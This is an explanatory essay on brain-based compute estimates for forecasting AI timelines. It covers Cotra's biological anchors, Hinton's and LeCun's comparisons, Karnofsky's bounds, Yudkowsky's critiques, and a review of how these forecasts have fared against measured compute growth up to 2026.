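Brains and language models differ most obviously in how they learn. According to *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input*, five million words is up to a year of what a child hears. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* notes that language models learn from billions or even trillions of words. At the child's rate, hearing ten trillion words would take about two million years.

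The gap in training data between language models and children is smaller for grammar than for everything else the models learn. The BabyLM Challenge has researchers train models on amounts of text closer to what a child hears, and the best of these models come close to human grammatical competence. Most of the trillions of words used to train larger models therefore seem to go towards facts and skills that no child has.

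However, small models do not learn the way children do. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* points out that even the most impressive entries in the challenge failed to produce and understand basic questions, which children manage by the age of two. The challenge also let models go through the same text many times, since it limited only the amount of text.

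Word counts also leave out much of what a child learns from. *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* criticizes the comparison, stressing that children use their bodies, interact with other people and get immediate feedback, whereas a language model gets a fixed collection of text. The size of the gap depends on whether all this counts as data, and forecasters who count differently have drawn opposite conclusions.

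### Hinton and LeCun

In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that the brain has 100 trillion connections and the largest language models have at most one trillion. Yet he estimated that GPT-4 had hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He concluded that backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's, and he abandoned his earlier view that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more.

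Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared amounts of data in 2024. A large language model trains on about 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each eye sends signals to the brain along a million fibres. LeCun assumed that each fibre carries ten bytes a second:

2,000,000 × 10 × 16,000 × 3,600 = 1.2 × 10^15 bytes

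LeCun rounded this to 10^15, fifty times the figure for the language model. He concluded that text contains too little information to produce human-level intelligence, and that AI has to learn from the physical world. He expects this to require a different kind of system.

| | Brain | Language model | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: connections | 10^14 | Up to 10^12 | Machines may learn better than brains |
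| LeCun: bytes of data | 10^15 by age four | 2 × 10^13 | Learning from text is not enough |
| Words | 5 million a year | Trillions | Machines learn far less efficiently |

Hinton's comparison leaves out experience. A person has lived about a billion seconds by age 32, so a brain with 10^14 connections has 100,000 for each second of experience. A model with 10^12 parameters trained on 10^13 tokens has a tenth of a parameter for each token. The model therefore has to store a lot in each parameter, while the brain has to learn a lot from each moment, so neither is simply the better learner.

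LeCun's result depends on how he counts the data. In later talks he assumed one byte per second for each fibre, which gave the child and the language model about the same amount of data. Moravec's figure of about ten signals a second supports the lower rate, if each signal is a yes or no. Most of the visual data is repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Children who are blind from birth miss nearly all of it, yet they learn to talk and reason.

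The two comparisons would change a forecast like Cotra's in opposite directions. Hinton's suggests that a much smaller model is enough. In Cotra's formula, dividing both the model's size and its number of parameters by 100 reduces training compute about 4,000 times. LeCun's suggests that the model must process more data, and fifty times as much data would take fifty times as much compute. He also doubts that today's kind of system would work at all, and no change to the formula can account for that.

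Each comparison depends most on an assumption it doesn't test. Hinton's assumes that knowledge of facts is a fair measure of intelligence, and LeCun's assumes that text lacks something AI requires. Kokotajlo's argument about missing properties applies to LeCun's comparison, since AI may not need a child's efficiency, just as aircraft did not need a bird's.

### Strange intelligence

In their arguments, Hinton and LeCun both treat "human-level" as a point that a machine either has or hasn't reached. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) reject this in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in a range of environments. Because there are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count, they conclude that any single scale ranking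 people, animals and machines would be arbitrary.

They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". Since AI has a different structure and history from ours, they expect it to be far better than people at some things and worse at others, sometimes within the same field. An image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a poodle, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. They argue that a bizarre mistake doesn't show that an AI system is unintelligent, and that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it has broad abilities. Linsley and colleagues found networks using watermarks, which is a good example of a strange method that produces a familiar result.

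If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, each ability requires a different amount of computation, so there is no single amount that human-level AI needs. The ratio between machine and brain computation can differ enormously between abilities, as it does between arithmetic and vision. An AI system with a tenth of the brain's computation might surpass people at mathematics and be worse than a child at tying shoelaces.

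Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale of ability loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. They cite evidence of weak correlations in people and animals but don't measure them in AI systems. If training larger models improves most abilities at once, one number could still summarise progress fairly well, even if the weight given to each ability is somewhat arbitrary.

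Cotra's forecast partly avoids the problem because she defines transformative AI by its effect on economic growth, which doesn't require a scale of intelligence. But she estimates how large such a system must be from the whole brain, including the parts that run the body and keep it out of danger. An AI system might not need those parts, but it might need to be much better than people at a few things to make up for what it can't do.

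## Medians, bounds and what to fall back on

If the brain does a lot of work that an AI system could skip, the brain's FLOP/s is a worse estimate of what the system needs but a safer upper limit. How useful a biological figure is therefore depends on what a forecaster uses it for. People in this dispute use such figures in at least five ways, and one side sometimes attacks a use that the other isn't defending.

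| Use | What the forecaster claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the estimate | The true requirement is as likely to be above this figure as below it | Moravec's 10^13 operations per second |
| Soft upper bound | People will probably need no more than this | Evolution's 10^41 FLOP |
| Lower bound | People will probably need at least this | Humbali's claim that AI is unlikely while the best supercomputers manage only 10^7 operations per second |
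| Existence proof | Some design works with this much | A brain that runs on about 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Default | Anyone who doubts their own estimate should move towards this figure | Humbali's advice to Yudkowsky |

The lower bound is the hardest to defend. The brain's figure would be a minimum only if engineers could never use computation better than the brain does, and in arithmetic they already do. Considering how far progress could go, Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a 1995 home computer. Many people still assume there is a minimum. One commenter on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* thought Cotra's report was most useful to people who assume one, because it shows that even the amounts they treat as minimums could become affordable well before 2100.

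### Karnofsky's bounds

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms of Cotra's method. Her calculation "acts as if" somebody will train one enormous model by brute-force trial and error, which he thinks almost certainly won't happen. He expects narrow AI systems to prove useful, attract money and data, and gradually take on broader work until some combination of them automates enough of science. The calculation also treats compute as the only obstacle, though developers also need researchers, experiments and, perhaps hardest of all, a way to let a system attempt the task a huge number of times.

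He contrasts Cotra's method with climate models, which are meant to include every major influence on temperature and produce a best estimate. Her method leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, so he doesn't think it can pick out the most likely year. He uses it instead to judge which probabilities are reasonable.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with | What he expects people to be able to afford |
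|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | Enough training in some plausible scenarios, but not if long tasks turn out to be important |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | Training a model ten times the brain's size on tasks that take a massive amount of computation to attempt once |
| 2100 | Two in three | One in three to 90% | As much computation as all animals in history have done |

Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most topics he would take that to mean a probability of 60% to 65%, but he thinks such a dramatic claim carries a burden of proof, so he lowers it to 50%.

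His 50% date is a median, whatever he calls it, and it is only eight years after Cotra's. The ranges provide the bounds. If Cotra's trends hold, an error of three or four orders of magnitude in the compute requirement moves the date by about ten years. That would be a serious error in a median, but it would hardly affect the claim that the chance by 2060 is between 25% and 75%.

Cotra reads her own result less cautiously. She reasons that once one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody will probably take it or a cheaper one, so her dates would be too late, if anything. But she also thinks her model overstates the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, when data shortages or slow testing could still delay it. On balance, she treats the result as a rough central estimate, so Karnofsky's defence supports his use of the method better than hers.

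### Can people search as well as evolution?

The total computation performed by evolution is an upper bound only if people can search for an intelligent design at least as efficiently as natural selection did. Shulman and Bostrom give good reasons to think they can. Much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also kept producing lethal mutations. Even where intelligence helped an animal, the extra energy and slower growth it required could outweigh the benefit. Engineers simulating evolution could select for intelligence directly, using increasingly difficult tests, and could intervene when the search got stuck.

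They also estimated what a rerun would cost. The world has about 10^19 insects. Giving each of them the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly makes 10^24 neurons, and another factor of ten covers all other animals. Simulating one neuron for one second takes anywhere from about 1 FLOP, in a model that lumps neurons together, to about 10^10 in a very detailed one. To get through a billion years of evolution in a single year, a computer would need:

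10^25 × 10^9 × (1 to 10^10) = 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s

Shulman and Bostrom put the low end at 10^31 FLOP per second, but their inputs give 10^34. With 10^34 as the low end, a year of computation takes between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Cotra's 10^41 is near the bottom of this range, so it works as an upper bound only if a very coarse simulation of each neuron suffices or engineers can greatly reduce the computation elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding evolution's inefficiencies could reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they know of no good way to narrow this down.

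These totals cover only the computation for brains, and simulating an environment could raise them. Evolution tested its animals in the real world, whereas engineers would have to compute the surroundings too. Shulman and Bostrom expect an artificial environment built to reward reasoning to work better than a copy of nature, and AI programs often learn in very simple worlds. But if the simulation had to be accurate down to the smallest physical detail, no foreseeable computer could run it.

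### Having compute and knowing how to use it

Yudkowsky objects that forecasters don't know that future researchers "can put in X amount of compute and get out Y result". His example is the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict people's film ratings. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models from about half a dozen families. A modern team with that much compute would probably train one larger model, but in 2007 nobody had a standard way to turn much more compute into better results.

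Chess provides a cleaner test. Another commenter on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* compared Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with a much later program. The later program could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the compute, but no realistic amount of extra compute could bring Fritz up to modern strength. Mark Xu, who also commented, suggested that more compute helps each algorithm only within a certain range, and that new algorithms matter largely because they extend that range.

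Xu's account offers some support for biological bounds. If researchers always find a good algorithm soon after the compute for it arrives, they should match biology by the time they can afford as much computation as biology used. Vanessa Kosoy replied that this argument works for one lifetime of learning or for all of evolution, but not for the anchors that get most of Cotra's weight. Those anchors describe a brain-sized network that learns by the methods of 2020, and nothing in biology learned that way. If those methods stop improving before they reach human level, these anchors give no limit.

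Yudkowsky's objection is weaker against the estimate based on evolution's total computation. He says rerunning evolution appealed to people because it "didn't require having any idea whatsoever" of how to design a mind. Researchers would still need a test that rewards intelligence and an environment to run it in, but that is much less to discover than a complete design. Karnofsky answers that researchers will have time to find whatever is missing, which is a reasonable guess but doesn't come from biology. He notes that the 80 years or so to 2100 are longer than the whole history of programmable computers, and argues that by then cheap compute would give companies a strong reason to solve the remaining problems.

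### Observers exist only where evolution succeeded

Even a perfect rerun of evolution might fail to produce intelligence, because our ancestors may have been lucky. We would see that intelligence evolved on Earth whether it evolves on most planets with life or, in Shulman and Bostrom's extreme case, on one in 10^1000. If it evolves on one in a thousand, engineers would need about a thousand reruns, which would raise the compute required from evolution's 10^41 FLOP to 10^44.

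Philosophers disagree about what observers may infer from their own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that there are many observers.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. With self-sampling alone, you were certain to be there after heads and had a 1% chance after tails, so the probability of heads is:

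1 / (1 + 0.01) = 100/101

If you also accept self-indication, you favoured tails by 100 to 1 before you looked at the room number, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Seeing the room number then cancels this preference, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

The self-indication assumption multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily by roughly 10^1000. That would settle the matter for forecasters, but some people will object to settling a biological question with almost no biological evidence. The self-sampling assumption alone leaves the odds unchanged, since every civilisation finds that its own ancestors evolved intelligence. Forecasters then have to rely on evidence that observers could have existed without seeing.

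For example, the last common ancestor of octopuses and people lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. People would be here whether or not octopuses had learned to use tools, so octopus tool use is evidence that simple nervous systems can develop complex learning without extraordinary luck. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites octopuses, crows and elephants as unbiased evidence. These animals don't provide such evidence about the origin of nervous systems, which evolved only once, or about the remaining distance from an elephant's abilities to a person's.

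The timing of evolution helps with that last stretch. Suppose intelligence requires n very unlikely steps, one after another. The chance of completing them within a time t is roughly proportional to t^n. Among planets where evolution finishes before the planet becomes uninhabitable, the share that finish in the first 80% of the available time is therefore:

0.8^n

People appeared when about 80% of Earth's habitable time had passed, with perhaps a billion years left. If there were seven steps, 21% of successful planets would be this early, compared with about one in five billion if there were a hundred. So there were probably only a few such steps, and it would be surprising if more than one had happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

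But the timing can't show how unlikely each step was. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks and we hear only from those who succeed. In the successful attempts, a lock that normally takes 100 hours and one that normally takes a million years would both have taken about a quarter of an hour.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". The evidence from octopuses and timing rules out many of the ways we could have been lucky, but not all of them, so a forecaster who uses evolution's total as a limit should keep some probability above it, as Cotra does with her last 10%.

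### A bound is still a connection

A bound also makes the two unknowns dependent, so Yudkowsky's remark about keys and locks still applies to a forecaster who uses bounds instead of medians. Even a very distant bound can affect a near-term forecast. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the requirement is between 10^26 FLOP and the bound, and spreads the probability evenly over the powers of ten. With a bound of 10^41, the chance that 10^31 FLOP is enough is 5/15, or 33%. If the bound rises to 10^51, the chance falls to 5/25, or 20%. The even spread links the bound to the near-term probability, and not everyone should accept it. Somebody who thinks the next decade depends on whether large neural networks keep improving has no reason to change their mind when a new estimate of the number of insects changes the bound.

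In his dialogue, Yudkowsky calls Cotra's method useless but also says that her estimate is predictably too high. His imaginary opponent from Open Philanthropy replies that he has to choose between these claims. If her route to AI would work, her estimate is a soft upper bound, because people will probably find a route that needs less compute. If it wouldn't work, the real requirement could be higher than her estimate, so he can't be sure that the estimate is too high.

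Yudkowsky admits "there's some justice to that" and separates the two claims. He now says we can learn very little about dates from her method, and that he expects AI sooner because of his own, unrelated view of it. These claims are consistent, but the second depends on a view he only partly explains. He has avoided working out a median year, though he accepts that he behaves as if it were well before 2050. He also still calls the old estimate of 10^43 operations for evolution a predictable overestimate, which amounts to using it as an upper bound, even though he says it isn't a relevant fact.

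For people who insist on using biology, he offers a method he considers less bad, which is to treat the computing requirement as moving over time from what evolution used towards what one brain uses. In 1960, the best way researchers knew to use an unlimited computer might have been to run a giant evolutionary contest between programs, which would have taken 10^43 operations. Training by gradual adjustment, now a known method, has reduced the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, and further discoveries should bring it closer to what the brain uses.

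Kokotajlo objected in a comment that Cotra's framework already does this. The rates are similar. Ten orders of magnitude in about 60 years is one every six years, while a requirement that halves every two and a half years falls by one order of magnitude in about eight. Yudkowsky differs from Cotra in expecting the requirement to fall in jumps that outsiders can't foresee, rather than steadily, so he advises against using his picture to calculate a date. He calls the picture "nothing but a clever argument" for people who will make that mistake anyway.

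### The brain as proof that little compute can be enough

Using the brain only as an existence proof avoids most of these problems. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, there is a design that runs on about 10^15 FLOP/s and learns what an adult knows with about 10^24 FLOP, however lucky evolution was and however much computation it used. This doesn't help predict when engineers will find such a design. The 10^24 FLOP also leaves out the search that produced the newborn's brain, and engineers may have to repeat part of that search before they can build anything as efficient.

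Two arguments from 2025 rely on the brain in this way. Steven Byrnes, the physicist who calculated the losses in computer wires, argued that the brain learns in a much more powerful way than large language models do. He expects researchers to discover something like it eventually, and he thinks AI that learns this way will need remarkably little compute. If he is right, the compute requirement will drop suddenly when somebody makes the discovery, rather than gradually as in Cotra's model, and there may be no giant training run beforehand to warn everyone else.

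Tom Davidson and colleagues used human learning to help estimate how far software efficiency could rise once AI systems do AI research themselves. Cotra's lifetime anchor illustrates the reasoning. Its median is ten thousand times the compute a person needs, so if machines could learn as efficiently as people, later systems could reach the same ability with a ten-thousandth of the compute. With Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain, the possible improvement is two to six orders of magnitude. It could be larger, because nothing suggests that the brain is the most efficient learner possible.

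In this kind of argument, a higher count of the brain's operations leaves less proven room for making AI cheaper. An overcount, such as the one in Carlsmith's example of the V100 chip, therefore only makes the argument too cautious.

### Widening the range and reverting to the brain

Humbali accepts that the figure of 10^43 operations for evolution might be wrong. But he says the error could go in either direction, so the forecaster should widen the range without moving its centre.

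Widening a forecast's range without moving its median makes sense only if nobody can guess the direction of the error. An estimate based on evolution is probably too high, since engineers should be able to avoid much of evolution's waste, so the median should fall too. Suppose a forecaster starts with a median of 10^41 FLOP and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The chance that 10^35 FLOP is enough is then about 0.1%, and widening the standard deviation to five orders of magnitude raises it to 12%. If the forecaster assumes instead that engineers will save between 0 and 20 orders of magnitude, with every amount equally likely, the chance is 70% and the median falls to 10^31 FLOP.

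Humbali also wants Yudkowsky to move towards the brain-based date simply because he might be wrong. The advice amounts to a weighted average:

New estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × default

Here w is how much people trust their own estimate. The formula makes sense if the default contains evidence they left out. Yudkowsky had considered the argument from the brain and rejected it, so moving towards its conclusion would give weight to reasoning he thinks is bad. He also asks why he should revert to this default rather than to the opinion of everybody on Earth. Humbali replies that the natural choice is himself and the people he spends time with.

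Some commenters objected more simply that a probability distribution already includes the chance of being wrong, so a vague reminder of that chance is not new evidence and should change nothing. This holds for an ideal reasoner, but real people often give ranges that are too narrow, and someone with a record of doing so has good reason to adjust. Unlike Humbali, Yudkowsky has evidence about which way to adjust, and he moves his own dates a little later because events have tended to take longer than he guessed.

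Falling back on a brain-based estimate makes more sense for people who have no view of their own, and Karnofsky wrote mainly for sceptics and the undecided. Yudkowsky says clearly that Open Philanthropy does not argue like Humbali.

### Maximum entropy over dates

Humbali next argues from entropy. Yudkowsky puts more probability on the years before 2050 than Cotra does, so in Humbali's view his distribution is more concentrated and has lower entropy. Humbali concludes that, to the extent that Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should move towards higher entropy, and therefore towards a later date.

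Yudkowsky replies with a distribution whose median is 50,000 years from now. Its entropy is far higher than Cotra's, but anyone who holds it is about 99% sure that AI will not arrive in the next thousand years, which even Humbali has to call overconfident. Higher entropy also doesn't always mean a later date. As another commenter noted, moving some probability from the peak around 2050 to the next few years would also make Cotra's distribution more even.

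The AI researcher David Dalrymple identified the underlying mistake. Entropy is defined only relative to a set of starting weights:

H = −Σ p × log(p / m)

In this formula, p is the probability of each option and m is its starting weight. If the weights add up to one and nothing else is known, H is highest when p equals m, so the principle of maximum entropy returns the starting weights.

Each card in a shuffled pack should get equal weight, because swapping the names of two cards changes nothing that matters. But reversing the order of years would completely change the problem, so symmetry gives no reason to weight them equally. Suppose someone is sure that AI will arrive between 1 and 100 years from now. Equal weight for each year gives a median of about 50 years, while equal weight for each doubling of the waiting time gives a median of 10, and both are maximum-entropy distributions. If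 there is no latest possible year, equal weight for each year doesn't give a distribution, because the probability can always spread out further.

The same choice arises with compute. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over every number of FLOP between 10^24 and 10^41 puts 90% of it above 10^40. Forecasters usually spread it evenly over powers of ten instead, which is much more sensible, but they do so because of what they know about technology.

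### Averaging the anchors

Yudkowsky thinks that combining several estimates is not an adequate response to doubt if the underlying approach is wrong, because "doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you". He compares Cotra's report to finding several ways of guessing the IQ in his joke law about destroying the Earth, and then mixing the results.

Whether averaging helps depends on where the errors come from. Suppose each estimate, in powers of ten, has an error with two parts. One comes from an input that all the estimates use and has a standard deviation of 2. The other is particular to each estimate and has a standard deviation of 1. The average of n estimates then has a typical error of:

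√(2² + 1²/n)

| Number of estimates | Typical error if they share the input | Typical error if all their errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.22 |

A hundred estimates with independent errors would together be ten times as accurate as one. These estimates share an input, so combining them is hardly better than using any single one. They may still agree closely, and a reader could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation.

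Five of Cotra's six anchors use her figure for the brain's FLOP/s, and together they have 80% of the weight. If the true figure is 10^17 instead of 10^15, all five would be too low, so their errors would not offset each other. The lifetime and genome anchors would be off by about two orders of magnitude, and the three neural network anchors by about 3.6, since a larger model also needs more data. With Cotra's weights, the average error across the five would be 3.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 2,000.

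Cotra mixes whole distributions rather than averaging in this way, so the result covers everything from the lifetime anchor to evolution and beyond. This keeps the uncertainty about the brain, which averaging would wrongly appear to shrink. Yudkowsky's criticism is therefore unfair if he means that she expected the errors to cancel. He makes a better point about her readers, who may trust the conclusion more because so many calculations lie behind it.

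His own fallback is to stop relying on a date. He thinks anyone without inside knowledge should plan for no more than two years' warning, and perhaps for none. Karnofsky wants the estimate mainly to decide how seriously to take the possibility that this is the most important century in history. A ten-year error in the median would make little difference to either of them, but it would matter a lot to someone deciding whether to start a long degree.

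## How brain-based forecasts have fared

It is too early to judge these forecasts, because by December 2026 AI had not produced the tenfold speedup of the world economy that Cotra's definition requires. But enough has happened to check the figures behind them and see which dates still look plausible. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander says current estimates for human-level AI mostly run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. A corrected version of Cotra's approach gives about 2030. That date is useful for comparison with the older forecasts, though it is also a forecast.

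### What Moravec and Kurzweil predicted

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* opens with an imaginary Moravec predicting strong AI in "2010 or thereabouts". But Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and others think the real Moravec expected the hardware by 2010 and capable machines decades later.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec projected that a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain's computing power before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common by 2038. Ten years later, in *Robot*, he predicted that robots would be about as clever as lizards in 2010, mice in 2020, monkeys in 2030 and people in 2040.

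Moravec explained the delay by arguing that AI programs had gained almost no computing power between 1960 and 1990, because as computers got cheaper, more researchers got small machines of their own. On that view, AI has to wait until an ordinary researcher can afford hardware as powerful as a brain. Moravec gave 2010 as the date for the first sufficient hardware and expected the minds to come later. Yudkowsky's reading is understandable, since the book mentions supercomputers equivalent to a human by 2010, and even Karnofsky took the prediction to be 2010 to 2020.

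By 2017 a $700 graphics card could perform 10^13 operations per second, Moravec's original figure for the brain, but no human-level AI followed. His later figure of 10^14 fits the timing better, since a card that came close to it went on sale for about $1,600 in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. This is partly a coincidence, because ChatGPT depended on a training run that cost far more than one graphics card, and Moravec had no estimate for training.

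If human-level AI arrives around 2030, Moravec's forecasts will have been eight to ten years too late, which is very good for forecasts made four or five decades ahead. His timetable for robots has done badly. It had robots as adaptable as a mouse by 2020, but none were, and AI systems have learned to write software before learning to tidy a kitchen.

Kurzweil has the opposite record. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second by about 2023. The 2022 card delivers about 5 × 10^13 per $1,000 in ordinary arithmetic, which is 200 times less, or about 50 times less in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. Yet by 1999 he had already given 2029 as the date for a machine that could pass as human in conversation, and that still looks reasonable as a date for human-level AI. Since he could be right about the date despite being wrong about when the hardware would match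 the brain, a correct date would be little evidence for the method.

### Cotra's revisions

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040. She said the change came mostly from further thought and conversation, not from events. According to a summary of her February 2026 interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, she now expects AI that beats the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. That milestone differs slightly from transformative AI, but she clearly expects advanced AI much sooner than she did.

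Her short-range forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, the best AI system could complete software tasks that take a human expert about five hours, succeeding half the time. Her median guess was that this would rise to 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. That estimate is very rough, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, because the test contains few tasks that long. She raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

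In the same piece she gave a 10% chance that AI would be doing all AI research and development, without people, by the end of 2026. That hasn't happened, but AI is already speeding up the work. METR, the testing organisation where Cotra now works, investigated progress inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post from November 2026, summarises the results. Capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing part of the research.

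In these short-range forecasts, Cotra extrapolates from the measured performance of AI systems and does not use comparisons with the brain. Nobody could have extrapolated this way in 2020, when AI systems could hardly complete any useful task alone.

### Why the 2050 date was probably too late

Alexander's review relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra and Davidson with Epoch AI's measurements. The table gives annual growth as a multiple. The 2.8 is calculated from the other two figures in its column.

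| | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used in training | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Effective compute is the product of the other two rows. Measured in powers of ten, about three-quarters of the error comes from algorithms. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast prices would fall. The forecasters didn't account for training runs getting longer, which added a little more.

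The study of image classifiers that Cotra relied on implied a halving time of 16 months. Christiano told her that an older study of six other fields suggested 13 to 36 months. She chose a slower rate than her main source because both studies covered narrow problems with clear scores that many researchers could work on directly, and nobody could yet practise on a transformative task. This sensible concern moved her estimate in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and is slow on easy tasks where researchers have already found most of the improvements, like the one in her main source.

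Even without the adjustment, 16 months gives growth of only 1.7 times a year. She would still have been too slow, though by less.

Alexander describes the whole journey from the AI of 2020 to human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute. At a constant rate, the time this takes is:

12 / log10(3.6) = 21.6 years

12 / log10(10.7) = 11.7 years

The first figure leads to 2042 and the second to about 2032. Even the later date is well before Cotra's median, because she expected spending growth to slow once companies were spending as much as they could afford.

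Cotra's forecast also understated the uncertainty. It gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher who reviewed the model in 2022, pointed out that it should have used distributions instead of single values for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices. Cotra treated the brain's computation as uncertain by many orders of magnitude but treated these rates, which mattered more, as known. The blogger nostalgebraist had similarly complained that an elaborate model rested on one or two trends to which Cotra had given little time.

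Crox's report card made two changes to Davidson's model. The corrected growth rates alone move full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Cutting the compute requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, measured with 2022 algorithms, moves it to 2032 on its own. The two changes together give late 2028, and Crox arrives at 2030 after allowing for slower future growth and averaging several scenarios. Alexander attributes the 2030 date to the corrected growth rates, but it also depends on the lower compute requirement.

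Crox based the new requirement on AI systems rather than the brain. He guessed that the systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes six more orders of magnitude. Biology still plays a small part, because Davidson based the six orders partly on how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. The 2.5% is also uncertain, and Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. He reached the date of 2030 partly by correcting the brain-based forecast and partly by replacing its biological estimate with one from machines.

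### Whether the brain figure did any work

Alexander finds that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, because the anchors above and below it roughly cancel out. He can't decide whether the method worked as intended or was lucky.

This result reflects Cotra's choice of weights more than anything about the brain. She put most weight on the middle of her range, so removing both ends leaves the middle where it was. The remaining anchor still depends on the brain's FLOP/s, so testing whether that figure matters requires changing it while holding everything else fixed.

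A tenfold higher brain figure raises Cotra's training compute about sixtyfold, but at the measured growth of 10.7 times a year, this delays the forecast date by only 1.7 years. A hundredfold error in the brain figure would move the date by about three and a half years, whereas the wrong growth rates in the straight-line calculation above moved it by ten. Fast growth has therefore reduced the effect of errors in the biology on the date. This makes the forecast more reliable, but it also makes an accurate date poor evidence that the biology was right.

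A cruder method would have done about as well. Someone in 2020 who knew only that the requirement was above the 10^23 FLOP of the largest existing model and probably below evolution's 10^41 could have guessed the midpoint on a log scale, 10^32 FLOP. Compute growing at the measured rate reaches that level about two and a half years before Cotra's medium-horizon median. The guess relies on biology for the upper limit, but doesn't require estimates of the brain's speed, the number of synapses or the length of a generation.

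Kokotajlo's experience with the model also suggests that other inputs determined the date. He recalls changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet at the time to what he believed, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asks why anyone should trust a method that gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who chooses the inputs. Kokotajlo answers that working with the model changed his intuitions, not the other way round. He may well be right about his own case. If so, the spreadsheet helped him organise what he already knew about AI, with the brain supplying a scale.

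### Recent training compute beside the anchors

The largest training runs have grown roughly as Cotra expected. She projected a billion-dollar run for 2025, which would have used about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10^26 FLOP is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI had also reduced its training compute for a while. Its earlier models had each used about a hundred times as much compute as the last, and GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue that trend. Instead, GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor in the first stage of training, partly because OpenAI lacked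 chips and partly because researchers had found ways to improve performance with less compute, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Cotra's anchors assume the methods of 2020, so a fair comparison must adjust a 2026 model's compute for six years of algorithmic progress. If progress is threefold a year, 10^26 FLOP is multiplied by 3^6, or 729, to give about 7 × 10^28 FLOP. The next table shows how many orders of magnitude remain between such a model and each anchor's median at this rate, at Cotra's slower rate, and at a sixfold rate in case measured progress is too low.

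| Anchor | At 1.3 a year | At 3 a year | At 6 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, 10^28 | 1.3 | Passed by 0.9 | Passed by 2.7 |
| Short horizon, 10^31 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Genome, 3 × 10^33 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Medium horizon, 3 × 10^34 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Long horizon, 10^38 | 11.3 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| Evolution, 10^41 | 14.3 | 12.1 | 10.3 |

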